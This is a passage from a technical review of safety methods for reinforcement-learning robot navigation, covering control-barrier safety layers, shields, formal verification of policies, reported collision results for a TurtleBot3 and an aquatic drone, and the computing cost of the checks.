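2. After training, the researchers define a region around each of these observations. They use ε-ProVe, the sampling tool described earlier, to find the parts where the policy would act unsafely. What remains is the safe set.
3. As the robot drives, the policy proposes a forward speed and a turning speed.
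4. The layer tests the proposal with a control barrier function, a formula that is positive while the robot is far enough from an obstacle and zero at the minimum safe distance.
5. If the proposal would bring that value down too quickly, the layer finds the smallest change to the two speeds that prevents it. Otherwise it leaves them alone.
6. A low-level controller works out the motor commands that will produce the corrected speeds.

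The barrier function is

$$h = \lVert p - p_{\text{obs}} \rVert^2 - d^2$$

where $p$ is the robot's position, $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the obstacle's position and $d$ is the safe distance. The corrected speeds must satisfy

$$\dot h + \alpha(h) \ge 0$$

Here $\dot h$ is how fast $h$ is changing, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero when $h$ is zero. The robot may approach an obstacle, but more and more slowly.

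Suppose $d$ is 0.3 metres, $\alpha(h)$ is simply $h$, and the robot is heading straight for an obstacle at distance $D$. Its speed can be at most $(D^2 - d^2)/(2D)$. The limit is 0.46 metres per second at a distance of one metre, 0.16 at half a metre, and zero at 0.3 metres. A TurtleBot3 with a top speed of 0.22 metres per second would drive normally at first, then slow down, and never reach the obstacle.

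The published formula sets the safe distance to the larger of a fixed threshold and the squared distance to the centre of an unsafe area. Oddly, this requires a robot far from an unsafe area to keep further from obstacles than a robot near the area. The constraint for the TurtleBot3 also treats turning as if it moved the robot sideways, which doesn't match the motion equations in the same paper. The working code may differ from these formulas, but the mathematics guarantees safety only if they describe the robot correctly.

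The method also depends on information that a mapless policy doesn't always have. It needs the robot's position and a model of how the robot moves, which is simple for a TurtleBot3 but includes drag and buoyancy for an aquatic drone. The sensors also have to detect each obstacle and locate it accurately. The TurtleBot3 tests used only stationary obstacles. The safe set is approximate, because ε-ProVe can miss small unsafe areas.

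### What the layer changed

In *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, Marzari and colleagues report results for the aquatic drone in simulation. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Policy | Reached the goal | Collided | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 84.2% | 11.22% | 4.6% |
| Plain PPO with the layer | 87.0% | 0% | 13.0% |
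| Collision penalty | 89.7% | Near zero | About 10% |
| Collision penalty with the layer | 96.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Lagrangian PPO | 84.0% | Near zero | About 16% |
| Lagrangian PPO with the layer | 94.0% | 0% | 6.0% |

For plain PPO, the layer prevented every collision, but most of the trips that would have ended in a collision still did not reach the goal. Success rose by 2.8 percentage points, well within the variation between runs, while trips that neither arrived nor collided rose by 8.4 points. Stopping short of an obstacle is much better than hitting it, but it does not get the drone around the obstacle to the goal.

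The other two policies had almost no collisions to prevent, yet their success rates rose by 7 and 10 points. Marzari and colleagues explain that policies trained under strict safety requirements tend to stay still, and the layer can get them moving again. They add that the layer can't give a policy navigation skills, so the robot will still fail wherever the policy hasn't learned to reach the goal.

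In their 2025 control-barrier paper, Marzari and colleagues also tested the policies from their three best Lagrangian PPO training runs on a real TurtleBot3. Without the control-barrier layer, the robot reached the goal on 72.7% of trips and collided on 24.9%. With the layer, it reached the goal on every trip and never collided.

The first result suggests that good safety scores in simulation don't guarantee safety on a real robot. The real robot crashed on about a quarter of its trips, even though the tests used the best runs of the method that Marzari and colleagues considered the best compromise between safety and performance. Training had used a cost threshold of zero.

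The layer's perfect score is encouraging, but the sample is small. The paper gives averages over ten trajectories, which could mean ten trips in all or ten for each of the three policies. If the robot made 30 trips, the true collision rate with the layer could still be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence). If it made ten, the rate could be as high as 26%, so the test would hardly rule out the original rate.

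### Guarantees about outputs and guarantees about motion

A guarantee about a network's outputs has the form "for every input in this range, the action stays in that range". The verifier needs only the network's weights and the range of inputs. It doesn't use a model of how the robot moves, so it can't determine whether an action will cause a collision.

The formal part of He and colleagues' check, the violation values from formal verification, and the collision rules for the 780 policies are all guarantees of this kind. A person has to link them to real collisions, for example by measuring that a TurtleBot3 cannot safely drive forward when an obstacle is within 18.5 centimetres.

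The network's action changes the robot's position, which changes the sensor readings, which change the next action. To guarantee anything about the moving robot, a verifier therefore needs a model of the robot's motion and surroundings as well as the network, and errors in the verifier's approximations build up with each step.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, ran such a calculation while a simulated TurtleBot3 drove. Every 0.2 seconds, a tool called POLAR-Express calculated an area containing every position the robot could reach over the next ten steps. If this area overlapped an obstacle, a backup controller took over and steered the robot around it. The network regained control once its predicted path was clear.

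This was an easier problem than mapless navigation. The network received only the robot's position and heading, estimated by matching laser readings to a map, so the verifier didn't have to predict future laser scans. The network had also learned by imitating a conventional planner in an empty room rather than by reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues assumed the backup controller was safe, so the proof covers only the periods when the network was driving.

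Even a guarantee about motion holds only if the model is accurate. *Case Study* (2019) describes tests of verified neural networks on a real, small autonomous racing car. The car drove safely roughly 90% of the time when all reflective surfaces were covered, and lidar faults caused the crashes that did occur. It crashed more often when the surfaces were uncovered.

Shiny surfaces, such as metal, caused the problem by reflecting laser beams away from the sensor. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that these reflections look like gaps, so a solid wall can appear to have an opening. The team behind the 2019 tests reproduced the crashes in simulation by adding similar faults, but could not train a network to handle these faults.

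The same fault could cause Marzari and colleagues' safety layer to fail, because the layer only keeps the robot away from obstacles that the sensors detect. If the sensors read a wall as open space, the layer would not slow the robot down for it.

### What the checks cost

At 2.5 seconds per state, VIA's check would take about 32 hours for 500 trips of average length, even with ten parallel threads on a server processor. The check is fast enough for evaluating a finished policy, but far too slow for a moving robot that has to act several times a second.

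Checking a policy also requires a small network. Amir and colleagues used layers of 16 units instead of the 64 in earlier work, fewer even than VIA's 26, and found that the policies were about as accurate. Checking the collision rules usually took seconds, checking for two-step loops took minutes, and checking for 12-step loops usually took a few hours. Of all the checks, 9.6% reached the 12-hour limit without an answer.

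Yang and colleagues' check was fast enough to run while the robot was moving, but only over a short horizon. With 15 steps instead of 10, it took 0.26 seconds, longer than the 0.2 seconds available. Looking further ahead also made the robot more cautious. With 30 steps, the backup controller drove for 32% of the trip instead of 27%, and the trip took about 89 seconds instead of 78.

Another way to reduce computation time is to check only the decisions that might be unsafe. Corsi and colleagues used a shield, a program that tests actions against logical rules and replaces any that break them. In mapless navigation, running the shield at every step made an episode take 4.4 to 4.8 times as long to compute. They then used ε-ProVe to find regions where the policy was already safe and switched the shield off there, which reduced the figure to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. The reduction depended heavily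 on the policy, because the shield was needed on 1.3% of steps for one policy and 61.7% for another.

In Particle World, they also used Marabou to prove that the policy was safe wherever the shield was off, which took about two hours per policy on a computing cluster. They skipped this step for mapless navigation to save time, so the robot sometimes drove without its shield in regions that ε-ProVe had found safe with high probability but nobody had formally verified.
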